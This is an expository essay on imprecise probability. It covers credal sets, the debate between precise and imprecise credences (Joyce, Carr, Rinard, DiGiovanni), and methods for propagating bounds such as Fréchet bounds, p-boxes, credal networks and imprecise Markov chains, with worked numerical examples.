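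Jesse Clifton discusses the factory in an appendix to DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), an essay against the view that beliefs must always be precise. He suggests that a range is easier to justify here than any one number. With a set, people don't have to choose a single description, but they still have to decide which ones to include. Length and area alone give a range of 1/4 to 1/2, and adding volume lowers the bottom to 1/8. Spreading credence evenly over the side's k-th power gives (1/2)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows and 1 as k shrinks towards 0. Including every positive power therefore gives bounds of 0 and 1.

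Clifton also considers applying indifference only to the quantity that explains the others. If a worker sets the length on a dial, there is more reason to apply indifference to length than to area. This helps people who know how the factory works, but they already have more than thin evidence.

The same problem arises in climate models. The time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls are inversely related, so they describe essentially the same thing. Suppose the ice stays between one and two hours. Indifference over the time gives a probability of 1/2 that it stays less than 90 minutes, and indifference over the rate gives 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a general version of this problem from the philosopher Jake Chandler. He argues that someone who has suspended judgement about a quantity should treat equal-sized ranges of it alike, and should also have suspended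 judgement about its inverse. But no single distribution can give equal probability to equal-sized ranges of both the quantity and its inverse.

The vacuous set can do both, but it has serious problems of its own. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Susanna Rinard argues that responding to a lack of evidence with the whole range from 0 to 1 conflicts with plausible judgements about which of two things is more likely, and in some cases makes it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose one urn holds only green marbles and nobody knows anything about a second urn. Most people would be more confident of drawing green from the first. But some model in the vacuous set also gives green probability 1 for the second urn, so the first isn't the better bet under every model.

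### Two coins with the same credence

Someone may know that one coin is fair but have never seen a second coin tossed. The natural credence in heads is 0.5 for both, but far more evidence supports it for the fair coin. The philosopher James Joyce calls this a difference in the weight of the evidence, meaning how much of it there is. The balance of the evidence, meaning how far it favours one answer over the other, is even for both coins. Keynes had already observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always gives the conclusion "a more substantial basis".

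A credal set can represent the difference between a fair coin and an untested one by giving heads a probability of exactly 0.5 for the first and a range from 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of precise credences reply that a single distribution represents this difference too, through what the philosopher Brian Skyrms called resilience. A credence is resilient if new evidence would move it very little.

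| | Fair coin | Untested coin, uniform prior | Untested coin, every bias in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on the next toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Heads after three heads in a row | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 to 1 |
| Fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses | about 1 in 770 billion | 0.168 | 0 to 1 |

The uniform prior distinguishes the two coins on every question except the next toss. Updating on the three heads also changes the predictions from the uniform prior, but not those from the vacuous set. So precise credences can reflect thin evidence.

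Resilience can't justify many people's preference for betting on the fair coin over the untested one. If each bet pays $1 on heads, an orthodox Bayesian values both at 50 cents, however fragile one of the credences is. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a rule could mark down bets on fragile credences, but such a rule would depart from orthodox Bayesianism as much as credal sets do. A Bayesian can instead call the preference a mistake, or attribute it to a reasonable suspicion that whoever offers a bet on an untested coin knows something about it. With that suspicion added, a single distribution can produce the same choices.

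DiGiovanni uses an example to argue that low resilience and suspended judgement are different states. Suppose someone can't say whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. Then they learn that an open letter calling for a pause has 40,000 signatures, up from 34,000. If their credence that a pause lowers the risk had been exactly 0.5, this small piece of evidence would push it higher. DiGiovanni thinks they should still suspend judgement, because someone who had known about all 40,000 signatures from the start would have been just as unable to say.

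A set behaves the way DiGiovanni wants. Suppose its models give a hypothesis probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6, and a new fact is 1.1 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The bounds move to 0.32 and 0.62, still on either side of 0.5. The fact would have to be more than about 2.3 times as probable if the hypothesis is true to move every model above 0.5. A precise credence of 0.47 would also stay below 0.5 after the weaker evidence, but anyone who holds it already leans against the hypothesis. Someone with a precise credence leans neither way only at exactly 0.5, and any evidence for or against the hypothesis would move them from there.

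Walley tentatively suggested using the gap between the bounds to measure the weight of evidence, and William Peden (2018) applies imprecise probabilities to the problem despite the objections. The gap equals 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of X and "not X". On one reading, it shows how far the evidence fails to bear on X, so precise credences would imply that evidence always bears fully on everything. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, the gap does track the amount of data.

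A wide gap between the bounds can come from conflicting evidence as well as thin evidence. Suppose someone's bounds on heads are 0.45 and 0.55, and then one witness swears that the coin lands heads 70% of the time and another, equally reliable, swears that it does so 30% of the time. Someone who keeps a model for each witness now has bounds of 0.3 and 0.7, so the gap has widened even though they have more evidence. The gap can also be narrow when the only evidence is symmetry, as with the births in 1984. The width of a range therefore shows how far the models disagree, but finding out why requires looking at the evidence.

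### What a precise credence commits someone to

Joyce has a more specific complaint about the uniform prior for the untested coin. The prior makes every number of heads from 0 to 100 equally probable in 100 tosses, so it gives fewer than 17 heads a probability of 17/101, which is 1/606 more than 1/6. Anyone with this prior should therefore value a chance to win $100 on fewer than 17 heads about 17 cents more than a chance to win $100 on rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce questions whether ignorance about a coin justifies such a precise preference.

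Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson make a similar complaint. They compare a precise credence based on vague evidence to believing that the time is 4:03 and 36 seconds when the only available clock reads 4:03.

Jennifer Rose Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, replies that these complaints confuse a credence with a belief about chances. Someone whose credence in heads is 0.5 can consistently add that they have no idea what the coin's bias is and doubt that it is 0.5. The person reading the clock has a belief about the time, which the extra 36 seconds may well make false. A credence of 0.5 is more like a blood pressure, a precise fact about the person that adds nothing to what they claim about the coin.

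This seems right as a reply to the clock comparison, but it does less to address the 17 cents. Carr lets people doubt whether their credences are the rational ones, yet on the most conservative version of her view they keep betting by those credences. So someone with the uniform prior will still pay extra for the coin ticket, while admitting that the evidence may not support doing so.

A single distribution can also be provably overconfident. *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (Weatherson 2016) gives an example from Gordon Belot in which an endless stream of 0s and 1s arrives one digit at a time, and a person must judge whether the stream is periodic. The person succeeds if their credence that it is periodic eventually settles on the correct side of 1/2. Belot proved that any single distribution that evidence could sway in either direction must give probability 1 to its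 own eventual success. Yet the streams on which it succeeds form a meagre set, which is in one sense a tiny part of all the possible streams.

Weatherson argues that the result doesn't extend straightforwardly to credal sets. Suppose every model in a set gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to some theory on which the stream is certain to be periodic, and then only 0s arrive. Each model eventually becomes confident that the stream is periodic. But however many 0s have arrived, some models in the set are not yet confident, so a person who waits for all the models to agree never becomes confident. Such a person has no reason to be certain of success, and in this example they don't succeed. It is hard to count that as a clear advantage for sets, since the person is still undecided after a million 0s in a row.

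### Whether unclear evidence requires an unclear credence

Carr grants that evidence sometimes fails to support one credence over others. Carr's main objection is that this gives no one a duty to have an indeterminate credence. Suppose a friend promises a lecturer £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers to a lecture, and the lecturer's trousers are a borderline case of neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether the friend owes the money, but it doesn't follow that the friend must pay indeterminately, perhaps by hiding £100 somewhere near the lecturer. Similarly, Carr argues, when it is indeterminate which precise credence someone ought to have, they can hold a precise one and be uncertain whether it is the right one.

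The analogy has some force, but it relies on paying and not paying being the only options, and the two sides dispute whether belief offers a third. If a credence is a quantity in someone's psychology, like blood pressure, then at any moment it has a numerical value or something very close to one. DiGiovanni instead treats credences as judgements about how plausible things are, and people can decline to judge whether toothpaste is likelier than not without having implicitly answered the question.

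Carr's view also gives no advice about which credence to have about the bag. It requires people to withhold judgement about which credences are rational, so Carr says that recommending one would undermine the view. The person in the street still has to settle on a number, with no reason for choosing it.

Joyce says that a person's set contains the distributions that are compatible with their evidence. Defenders of sets must then explain how each of these precise distributions can be compatible with the evidence if it's irrational to hold any precise credence about the bag. Weatherson answers by comparing the set to a parliament. The whole body may make laws, but no member may do so alone, and it would be arrogant of any member to think otherwise. On this account, nobody has to regard any one distribution in the set as a reasonable state of mind.

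### Arbitrary endpoints

A range from 0.2 to 0.8 for toothpaste may be as arbitrary as a single credence of 0.45. Carr asks what evidence could require that range and rule out 0.2 to 0.80001. The imprecise Dirichlet model has the same problem, because its range depends on a parameter s that the evidence from the bag doesn't determine. When two of the three objects drawn are toothpaste, the model gives toothpaste a range of 0.4 to 0.8 if s = 2 and 0.5 to 0.75 if s = 1.

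One response is to allow several ranges as equally reasonable, but then a Bayesian can allow several precise credences on the same grounds. Another is to require the range 0 to 1 whenever the objective chances are unknown. Since people almost never know objective chances exactly, almost all their credences would be vacuous, and nobody could be more confident of one ordinary hypothesis than of another.

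A third option is to treat the endpoints as uncertain and use a set of candidate sets. This starts a regress, because the collection of candidate sets also has a boundary, which is no easier to justify. Rinard's *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness* (2017) concludes that sets of distributions, like single distributions, misdescribe people's beliefs, because the sets have perfectly precise endpoints. Rinard compares this to the problem of vague words. "Tall" has borderline cases, and there is no sharp line around the borderline cases either.

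DiGiovanni accepts most of this. On DiGiovanni's account, the norms that govern belief are vague, so no formal object will fit them perfectly, and people who need something to calculate with must draw a line somewhere. But drawing an exact edge around a vague range is arbitrary in the formal description, while choosing one way of weighing the evidence over others that are just as good is arbitrary in the belief itself. A precise credence requires both kinds of arbitrariness. A commenter objected that someone still has to decide which considerations are solid enough to narrow the range, and that this decision also rests on intuition. DiGiovanni concedes that there is no clean theory of how to do this, and replies that precise Bayesians have none either.

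Betting prices give some support to the claim that the endpoints matter less than the exact value of a single credence. An analyst with a credence of 0.45 and another with 0.55 will take opposite sides of a ticket that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the event occurs. Two analysts with ranges of 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.8 will never take opposite sides of the same ticket if they trade at Walley's buying and selling prices. As long as their ranges overlap, a disagreement about endpoints can at most lead one of them to trade when the other abstains.

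Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who says that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, yet the friend can defend the digits with the usual arguments for precise credences, such as that leaving digits out throws away information or that anyone with imprecise credences is open to exploitation. Clifton thinks that people who aren't persuaded have already accepted some imprecision and can only argue about how much.

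Commenters on the essay had two good replies. One was that a precise credence may be an ideal that people only approximate, in which case rounding to 0.5 is a practical matter. The other was that 0.5 is as precise a number as 0.50496847, and that the longer one sounds silly because it implies far too much resilience. These replies fit the rain case well, since the difference between the two numbers is worth about 50 cents on a $100 ticket. They fit the bag less well, because rounding doesn't explain why someone would hesitate between 0.2 and 0.8.

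### Weights from intuition

Few people regard all the numbers in their range as equally plausible. Someone who gives toothpaste a range of 0.2 to 0.8 may feel that 0.5 is a better answer than 0.21. These feelings could be turned into weights and used to average the distributions, and Carr thinks that defenders of sets will end up using weights anyway. The natural way to blur the endpoints is to give the distributions near the edge less weight. The weights then make the set unnecessary, since a distribution outside it just has weight zero. Carr identifies these weights with a person's credences about which distribution the evidence supports. On this reading, a blurred set is a more complicated version of an ordinary precise view.

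DiGiovanni replies that the weights are usually as unclear as the credences they were meant to settle. A person's intuitions about the weights conflict, and there may be no determinate way to combine them. Equal weights don't help because, as in the cube factory, the result depends on which quantity is weighted evenly. Spreading weight evenly over the probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8 gives an average probability of 0.5. Spreading it evenly over the odds on toothpaste, which run from 0.25 to 4, gives 0.63, and using the odds against toothpaste gives 0.37. Someone could average these methods, but the result would depend on which methods they had thought of.

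Elga raises a related difficulty for anyone who keeps the set but bets by its midpoint. With a range of 10% to 80%, that person must put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if the next item is toothpaste. If the evidence is too poor to justify a probability of 45%, it is hard to see how it could justify a price of $45.

DiGiovanni grants that the number someone would name if forced to may be the best precise answer, but denies that this makes it better than an imprecise one. Having an intuition that favors that number is evidence, and a person can update every model in the set on it without shrinking the set to a point.

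This reply is weakest where intuitions have a record of being right. Gregory Lewis, a critic DiGiovanni quotes, points out that forecasters who give precise probabilities for murky geopolitical events do better than chance, so discarding their tentative judgements would lose information. DiGiovanni is willing to grant the general point. Lewis in turn accepts that if someone really has no idea which members of a set are more plausible, refusing to choose when the members disagree seems rational.

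The forecasting record supports trusting a good forecaster's weights on some questions, such as next year's elections. But Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments produced much of that record, reports that in his earlier research experts' accuracy fell towards chance on forecasts about five years ahead. Keynes's example of a hopeless question was the price of copper in twenty years, and nobody has a comparable record on questions like that.

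## Carrying a set of models through a calculation

Most practical questions involve several uncertain quantities. The chance that a dam floods a village depends on the rainfall, the state of the spillway and the time it takes to warn people, and an analyst may have only a range for each. Propagation means working out bounds on the answer from the credal sets of the inputs. In principle, this takes two searches, one for the model that gives the smallest answer and one for the model that gives the largest.

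Suppose a machine has a cracked bearing (A) with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. An alarm sounds (B) with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 if the bearing is cracked, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if it isn't. Within any one model, the probability of an alarm is

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(B given not A)

The overall probability of an alarm is lowest when the alarm probabilities for cracked and sound bearings take their lowest values, 0.6 and 0.2. P(A), the probability of a crack, must also take its lowest value, 0.1, because cracked bearings set off the alarm more often than sound ones. The minimum is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. Setting all three probabilities to their highest values gives the maximum, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

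Interval arithmetic gives a wider range if it ignores that P(A) and P(not A) must add to 1. P(A) lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and P(not A) between 0.7 and 0.9. Using the lowest value of every term gives 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.20, and using the highest gives 0.60. But no model can assign a 10% chance to a cracked bearing and a 70% chance to a sound one.

Now suppose the alarm has sounded, and the question is how probable a crack is. P(A given B) is P(A and B) divided by P(B). Its bounds are 0.143 and 0.632, and four different models produce the four bounds in this example:

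| Bound | Value | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, lowest | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Alarm, highest | 0.52 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Crack given alarm, lowest | 0.143 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Crack given alarm, highest | 0.632 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

An analyst who kept only the bounds would know that P(A and B) lies between 0.06 and 0.24 and P(B) between 0.24 and 0.52. Dividing the first range by the second gives a probability of 0.115 to 1 for a crack given an alarm. The upper end would mean that there are no false alarms, although every model in the set has them. The analyst therefore has to keep the set of models until the last step.

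### When the search is easy

The formula for P(B) multiplies unknowns together, which makes the search look harder than it is. Write w for the probability of a crack with an alarm, x for a crack without one, y for an alarm without a crack, and z for neither. The information then becomes

w + x + y + z = 1

0.1 ≤ w + x ≤ 0.3

0.6(w + x) ≤ w ≤ 0.8(w + x)

0.2(y + z) ≤ y ≤ 0.4(y + z)

and the probability of an alarm is w + y. Nothing multiplies one unknown by another any more. Minimising or maximising a weighted sum under constraints of this kind is a linear programme, and standard software solves linear programmes with many thousands of unknowns.

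Checking extreme points also works. Each of the three inputs has two ends, which makes eight combinations, and the bounds on P(B) must be among them because P(B) is linear in the model. P(A given B) is a ratio, w/(w + y), but the same shortcut holds. Averaging two models averages the tops and the bottoms of their fractions, so the result lies between the two fractions. For example, the models behind 0.143 and 0.632 have the fractions 0.06/0.42 and 0.24/0.38, and their equal average gives 0.15/0.40, or 0.375. (The shortcut needs P(B) to be above zero in every model.)

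Checking only the extreme models can fail when the answer isn't linear in the model and isn't a ratio of this kind. Suppose a coin's bias p lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the tosses are independent, and the question is whether two tosses will differ. The probability is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 at both ends of the range and 0.5 in the middle, so someone who tried only the ends would report exactly 0.18.

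One bound can also be much harder to find than the other. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) derives sets of predictions for machine-learning models. Its upper bounds come from a convex programme, a smooth optimisation problem with a single best answer that software finds reliably. The search for a lower bound can have several separate best answers on the edge of the permitted region, and exploring the whole edge takes a lot of computation.

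### When nobody knows how two risks are connected

In a flood, a plant's main pump fails with probability 0.1 and its backup with probability 0.2. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.02. But the same debris might block both, or the crew might maintain the backup best when the main pump is in poor shape.

The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet published the bounds for this case in 1935:

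max(0, P(E) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(E and F) ≤ min(P(E), P(F))

max(P(E), P(F)) ≤ P(E or F) ≤ min(1, P(E) + P(F))

To see why these bounds hold, suppose there are 100 equally likely floods. The main pump fails in 10 of them and the backup in 20. Both pumps can fail in at most 10 floods, and possibly in none. If the pumps instead failed in 70 and 60 floods, both would have to fail in at least 30, because the 130 failures exceed the number of floods by 30.

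| Event | Independent pumps | Unknown dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail | 0.02 | 0 to 0.10 |
| At least one pump fails | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.30 |

Assuming independence matters far more for the probability that both pumps fail than for the probability that at least one does, and a backup usually exists to prevent a double failure. If the engineers are sure only that one pump's failure never makes the other's less likely, the lower bound on the probability of a double failure rises from 0 to 0.02. The same formulas work with ranges as inputs. For example, if P(E) lies between 0.7 and 0.8 and P(F) between 0.6 and 0.9, then P(E and F) lies between 0.3 and 0.8.

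The effect is just as large for quantities that vary continuously. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, multiplied two lognormal quantities (their logarithms are normally distributed) with medians of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 10% and 20% of their means. A simulation that assumes the quantities are independent gives a 6.5% probability that the product exceeds 14. Without any assumption about dependence, the probability could be anywhere from zero to 25%.

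The "or" rule explains most of that upper figure. The product can exceed 14 only if the smaller quantity exceeds 2.32 or the larger one exceeds 6.03, since 2.32 × 6.03 is just under 14. These events have probabilities of about 7% and 17%, so the probability that the product exceeds 14 is at most about 24%.

An obvious precaution is to repeat the simulation with every possible correlation between the two quantities. If their logarithms follow the usual joint normal distribution, the risk then runs from almost zero, at a correlation of −1, to about 13% at +1, which is only half of the true range. Correlation measures one simple kind of dependence, and the worst case here is a different kind, in which high values of one quantity go with moderately high values of the other. For the same reason, Ferson points out that zero correlation doesn't imply independence. Two quantities can have zero correlation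 in infinitely many ways, only one of which is independence.

### Ten numbers between 0 and 1

If an analyst adds ten quantities and knows only that each lies between 0 and 1, the most they can conclude is that the sum lies between 0 and 10.

A common alternative is to draw each quantity at random from a uniform distribution, add up the ten draws, and repeat many times. About 95% of the sums then fall between 3.2 and 6.8, and about one in 3,600 exceeds 8, because high draws for some quantities offset low draws for others. The analyst began with almost no information, so this fairly narrow forecast comes entirely from the added assumptions of uniformity and independence.

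| What the ten quantities are really like | Chance that the sum lies between 3.2 and 6.8 |
|---|---|
| Uniform and independent | 95% |
| Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently | 66% |
| Uniform, but all ten are always equal | 36% |
| Ten fixed numbers | 0% or 100% |

Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, argue that analysts should carry variability through a calculation with probability theory and ignorance with interval arithmetic. Variability is real variation, such as the differences in body weight within a population, while ignorance is a lack of knowledge about a value.

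Risk analysts disagree about how to calculate with numbers known only to lie within a range. Ferson once asked a mailing list for the product of two numbers, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 people who replied gave the interval 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third wanted a probability distribution, and most of them proposed simulating the product with uniformly distributed inputs.

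Ferson's argument explicitly relies on the view that probabilities in risk analysis should be frequencies. Someone who treats probability as degree of belief can use uniform distributions without claiming that anything in the world is uniform, but they still need a reason to treat the ten quantities as independent. If their beliefs about the quantities are independent, learning that nine of them exceed 0.9 would not change their beliefs about the tenth. People who know almost nothing about where the ten numbers came from would rarely accept that.

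The interval may be too wide to be useful. If the ten quantities are the errors of ten separate instruments, there may be good evidence that the errors are independent and average out, in which case the sum of all ten worst cases describes a very improbable coincidence. The analyst should include that evidence in the calculation. Independence alone does not narrow the interval, because ten errors fixed at their worst values would still be independent. The analyst also needs some knowledge of each error's distribution, such as its mean and spread.

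### Probability boxes

Most problems mix the two kinds of uncertainty. A probability box, or p-box, describes a quantity by bounds on its cumulative distribution function, which for each value x gives the probability that the quantity is x or less. A precise distribution is a p-box whose two bounds coincide. An interval is a p-box whose upper bound jumps from 0 to 1 at the interval's lower end and whose lower bound jumps from 0 to 1 at its upper end.

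Ferson multiplies a number somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3 by a lognormal quantity with a median of 5 and a standard deviation of 20% of its mean. If the number is 0.2, the product is 1 or less when the lognormal quantity is 5 or less, which happens half the time. If the number is 0.3, the lognormal quantity must be 3.33 or less, which happens 2% of the time. The p-box at 1 therefore runs from 0.02 to 0.50. Replacing the interval with a uniform distribution gives a single probability of about 0.15.

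A p-box is easy to store and compute with, but like other lists of bounds it leaves out information. In this example, it puts the probability that the product is at most 1.5 between 0.50 and 0.98. From the p-box alone, the probability that the product lies between 1 and 1.5 could be anything from 0 to 0.96. If the first number is a fixed but unmeasured constant, however, the correct range is 0.48 to 0.69.

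Analysts build p-boxes from whatever they know about a quantity, and *Constructing probability boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) collects the standard methods. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) gives a typical case, the inspection of imported cattle or other herd animals. A disease outbreak costs between 5 million and 20 million, with a mean of 10 million. The p-box puts the probability of a cost above 15 million between 0 and 0.5. The mean limits it to about one half, because half the probability at 5 million and half at 15 million already average 10 million. For comparison, Iskandar also fitted a bell-like curve with the same limits and mean, and a standard deviation of 2 million, which gives a probability of about 0.01. The extra precision comes from the curve's shape and standard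 deviation, which weren't part of the original information.

Iskandar's calculation has four uncertain inputs: the infection rate, the outbreak cost, and the test's rates of correct positive and correct negative results. It works in three steps:

1. Cut each input's probability scale into 20 equal slices. Each slice of a p-box corresponds to a range of values instead of a single value. For example, the slice from 55% to 60% gives outbreak costs between 5 million and 17.5 million.
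2. Combine the slices into 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 cells, and compute the smallest and largest loss in each cell.
3. Distribute the probability over the cells. Independence would fix every cell's share by multiplication. Under unknown dependence, a linear programme searches all the distributions that keep every input's own slices at 5% each.

The dependence enters only at the third step, so an analyst can see how much of the final width comes from each source of uncertainty. Analyses that ignored or simplified the dependence gave narrower ranges of outcomes. (To find the extreme losses in a cell, Iskandar tried its 16 corners. That is exact if raising any one input, with the others fixed, always moves the loss in the same direction. Otherwise the extremes may lie inside the cell, as with the two coin tosses.)

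### Credal networks

Models with many connected variables need a more compact description. A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences, plus a probability distribution for each variable given every combination of values of its parents, the variables that directly influence it. Multiplying these local distributions together gives the whole model. A credal network has the same diagram but a credal set in place of each local distribution. The cracked bearing and its alarm form a credal network with one arrow.

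The local sets alone don't determine how to combine them. The usual choice is the strong extension, which contains every joint distribution formed by multiplying one distribution from each local set, as in a Bayesian network, along with all weighted averages of these products. Each product defines an ordinary Bayesian network that respects the diagram's independence assumptions. The averages generally don't, for the reason that Kyburg and Pittarelli's coin illustrates, but including them doesn't change the bounds. Rocchi and colleagues use strong extensions with separately specified local sets, so a choice in one set never restricts the choice in another.

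The lowest and highest probabilities always occur at extreme points of the strong extension, but there may be far too many to check. Suppose a network has only three variables, two causes with four possible values each and one shared effect. The effect needs 16 local sets, one for each combination of the causes' values, and each cause needs one set. With four extreme points in each set, there are 4¹⁸ combinations, or about 69 billion. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) gives this figure, along with a larger network with three values per variable that has 3⁶⁹ combinations, a 33-digit number.

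Cleverer methods skip most of the combinations, but the problem remains hard in general. Ordinary Bayesian networks are easy to compute with if they are polytrees, meaning that no two variables are connected by more than one route. For credal networks, *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) proves that computing the bounds is NP-complete even for polytrees. A fast general method would therefore also give fast solutions to thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems that have no known fast solution. In networks with several routes between variables, computing the bounds belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder still, and *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) proves that restricting every variable to two values doesn't put it in an easier class.

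However, computing exact bounds takes a reasonable amount of time if the network is a polytree and every variable has two values. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) extends this to networks in which the tangled parts have precise probabilities and the imprecise parts connect them in a tree. These results concern the worst case, so a particular large network may still be manageable.

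### Imprecise Markov chains

A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present state. Suppose a shop is either busy or quiet each day, and its owner has two candidate rules for how one day affects the next. The numbers come from an example in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (Škulj, 2025). Under rule 1, the probability that tomorrow is busy is 0.2 if today is busy and 0.7 if today is quiet. Under rule 2, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. What share of days will be busy in the long run?

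The answer depends on what the set of rules means:

| Assumption | Long-run probability of a busy day |
|---|---|
| Rule 1 always applies | 0.467 |
| Rule 2 always applies | 0.556 |
| Either rule may apply on any day | 0.422 to 0.556 |
| The busy-day and quiet-day figures may each come from either rule, on any day | 0.299 to 0.670 |

Switching between rules can push the probability below what either rule alone would give. If the shop has settled at 0.556 under rule 2 and rule 1 then applies for one day, the next day's probability is 0.556 × 0.2 + 0.444 × 0.7 = 0.422. Running the calculation once with each rule gives a range of 0.467 to 0.556, which is valid only if the rule never changes. That is a sensible assumption when the mechanism is fixed but unmeasured, but a poor one for a shop whose customers change their habits.

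The widest range in the table is the easiest to compute, because the probabilities for each state vary separately. *Imprecise probabilities and some aspects of their connection with GTP* (de Cooman, 2010) describes a calculation that works backwards from the day in question. On the last step, the lowest probability of a busy day is 0.2 after a busy day and 0.5 after a quiet one. Because 0.2 is the lower of the two, the lowest probability one step earlier comes from making a busy day as likely as possible. Starting from a busy day, this gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32, and starting from a quiet day, it gives 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29. Repeating the step brings both numbers to 0.299.

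Each extra day adds the same small amount of work. Listing every sequence of choices would be impractical, because four combinations a day over 20 days make about a trillion sequences. De Cooman also states a theorem that the bounds converge to the same limits wherever the process began if, after enough steps, every state has an upper probability above zero from every starting point.

### Inner and outer bounds

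When exact bounds take too much computation, an analyst can approximate them with inner bounds, which lie within the true range, or outer bounds, which enclose it. Trying a list of models gives inner bounds, because every model on the list is possible but an untried one may give a more extreme result. These bounds are exact if the list includes the right extreme points, as when González-García and colleagues build a credal set from a few trained models and all their averages. Dropping a constraint gives outer bounds, because it can only add models. The careless range of 0.20 to 0.60 for the alarm is an outer bound, found by dropping the requirement that P(A) and P(not A) add to 1. Varying the shop's busy-day and quiet-day figures separately also gives outer bounds if only certain combinations of them are possible.

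Outer bounds are the useful kind for a safety case, because if an outer upper bound on the probability of failure is acceptable, the true upper bound is too. An inner upper bound doesn't give this assurance, however many models were used to compute it. Random search works especially poorly when there are many inputs. For example, a million random draws of ten numbers between 0 and 1 would probably never produce a sum above 9, though the true upper bound is 10.

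Engineers often use inner bounds to check another method. *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) simulates an object hitting a crash box, a part that absorbs energy by crumpling. The object's mass and speed are known only to lie within ranges, and five other inputs vary at random. The paper's new method, which needed only 200 representative simulations, gave slightly wider bounds than the inner bounds found by trying the end values of mass and speed. This check can expose bounds that are too narrow, but passing it doesn't prove that the new bounds are wide enough, because the true range may be wider than both.

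Methods meant to give outer bounds can also fail to contain the true range. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (2025) studies a way to handle chains of variables with less computation, assigning probability to groups of outcomes instead of single ones. One natural version sometimes gives a lower bound above the true one, so the paper restricts which groups may receive probability to prevent this.

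Simulation noise can make a list of models overstate the range, which it could otherwise only understate. Suppose 100 models all give an event a probability of exactly 0.1, and an analyst estimates each probability from a separate set of 1,000 random draws. By chance, the lowest estimate will typically be about 0.076 and the highest about 0.124, so the analyst reports a range even though the models all agree. Decadt, de Cooman and De Bock (2019), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for Imprecise Probabilities*, show that adding models can make this error worse.

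Their remedy is to draw one random sample and reuse it for every model, giving more weight to the draws that each model makes more probable. The estimates then tend to err in the same direction, so the comparison between models is less distorted. The estimated lower bound is still too low on average, but this average error doesn't grow, and usually shrinks, as the sample gets larger. *Imprecise Monte Carlo simulation and iterative importance sampling* (2018) adds a second estimate that errs on the high side, so that the two bracket the true lower bound.

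Reusing the sample can still fail if the set of models is too rich. Decadt and colleagues construct an infinite set in which each model rules out half of the possible values. However many values the computer draws, some model rules out all of them, so the estimated lower expected value is 0, although the true one is at least 1. The failure disappears if the analyst keeps only finitely many of those models, or if the models change smoothly enough from one to the next.

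## Learning from evidence with a set of models

The standard rule for updating a credal set on evidence, which statisticians call the generalised Bayes rule, is to drop any model that gave the evidence probability zero, condition each remaining model separately, and take the new bounds from the results. The dropped models can't be conditioned because that would mean dividing by zero. This rule gave the bounds of 0.143 and 0.632 on the probability of a cracked bearing after the alarm sounded.

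Ellsberg's urn illustrates both parts of the rule. Every model gives red a probability of 1/3, and blue's probability b lies between 0 and 2/3. If a friend truthfully reports that the marble isn't yellow, each model's probability for red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b), so the bounds on red widen from 1/3 to a range of 1/3 to 1. If the friend reports that the marble is yellow, the model with sixty blue marbles drops out, and the others all give red a probability of 0.

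Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, note that there is no single way to update an imprecise probability. Rival rules exist largely because the standard rule leaves some sets unchanged even when the evidence is strong, and makes others less precise whatever the evidence is.

### Bounds that never move

Rinard describes an urn in which either every marble is green or exactly one in ten is. Someone draws marbles one at a time and puts each one back. A green draw is ten times as probable if the urn is all green, so each one multiplies every model's odds on "all green" by ten.

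| Green marbles drawn | Bounds on "all green", starting from 0.01 to 0.99 | Starting from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 to 0.999 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 to 0.9999 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.91 to 0.99999 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 billion | almost exactly 1 | 0 to 1 |

The right-hand column doesn't change because updating multiplies each model's odds, which leaves a probability of 0 at 0 and a probability of 1 at 1. The models in between move to higher probabilities, but models that started lower reach the values the others had before. For example, the model that reaches 0.5 after two green marbles began at 1/101. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

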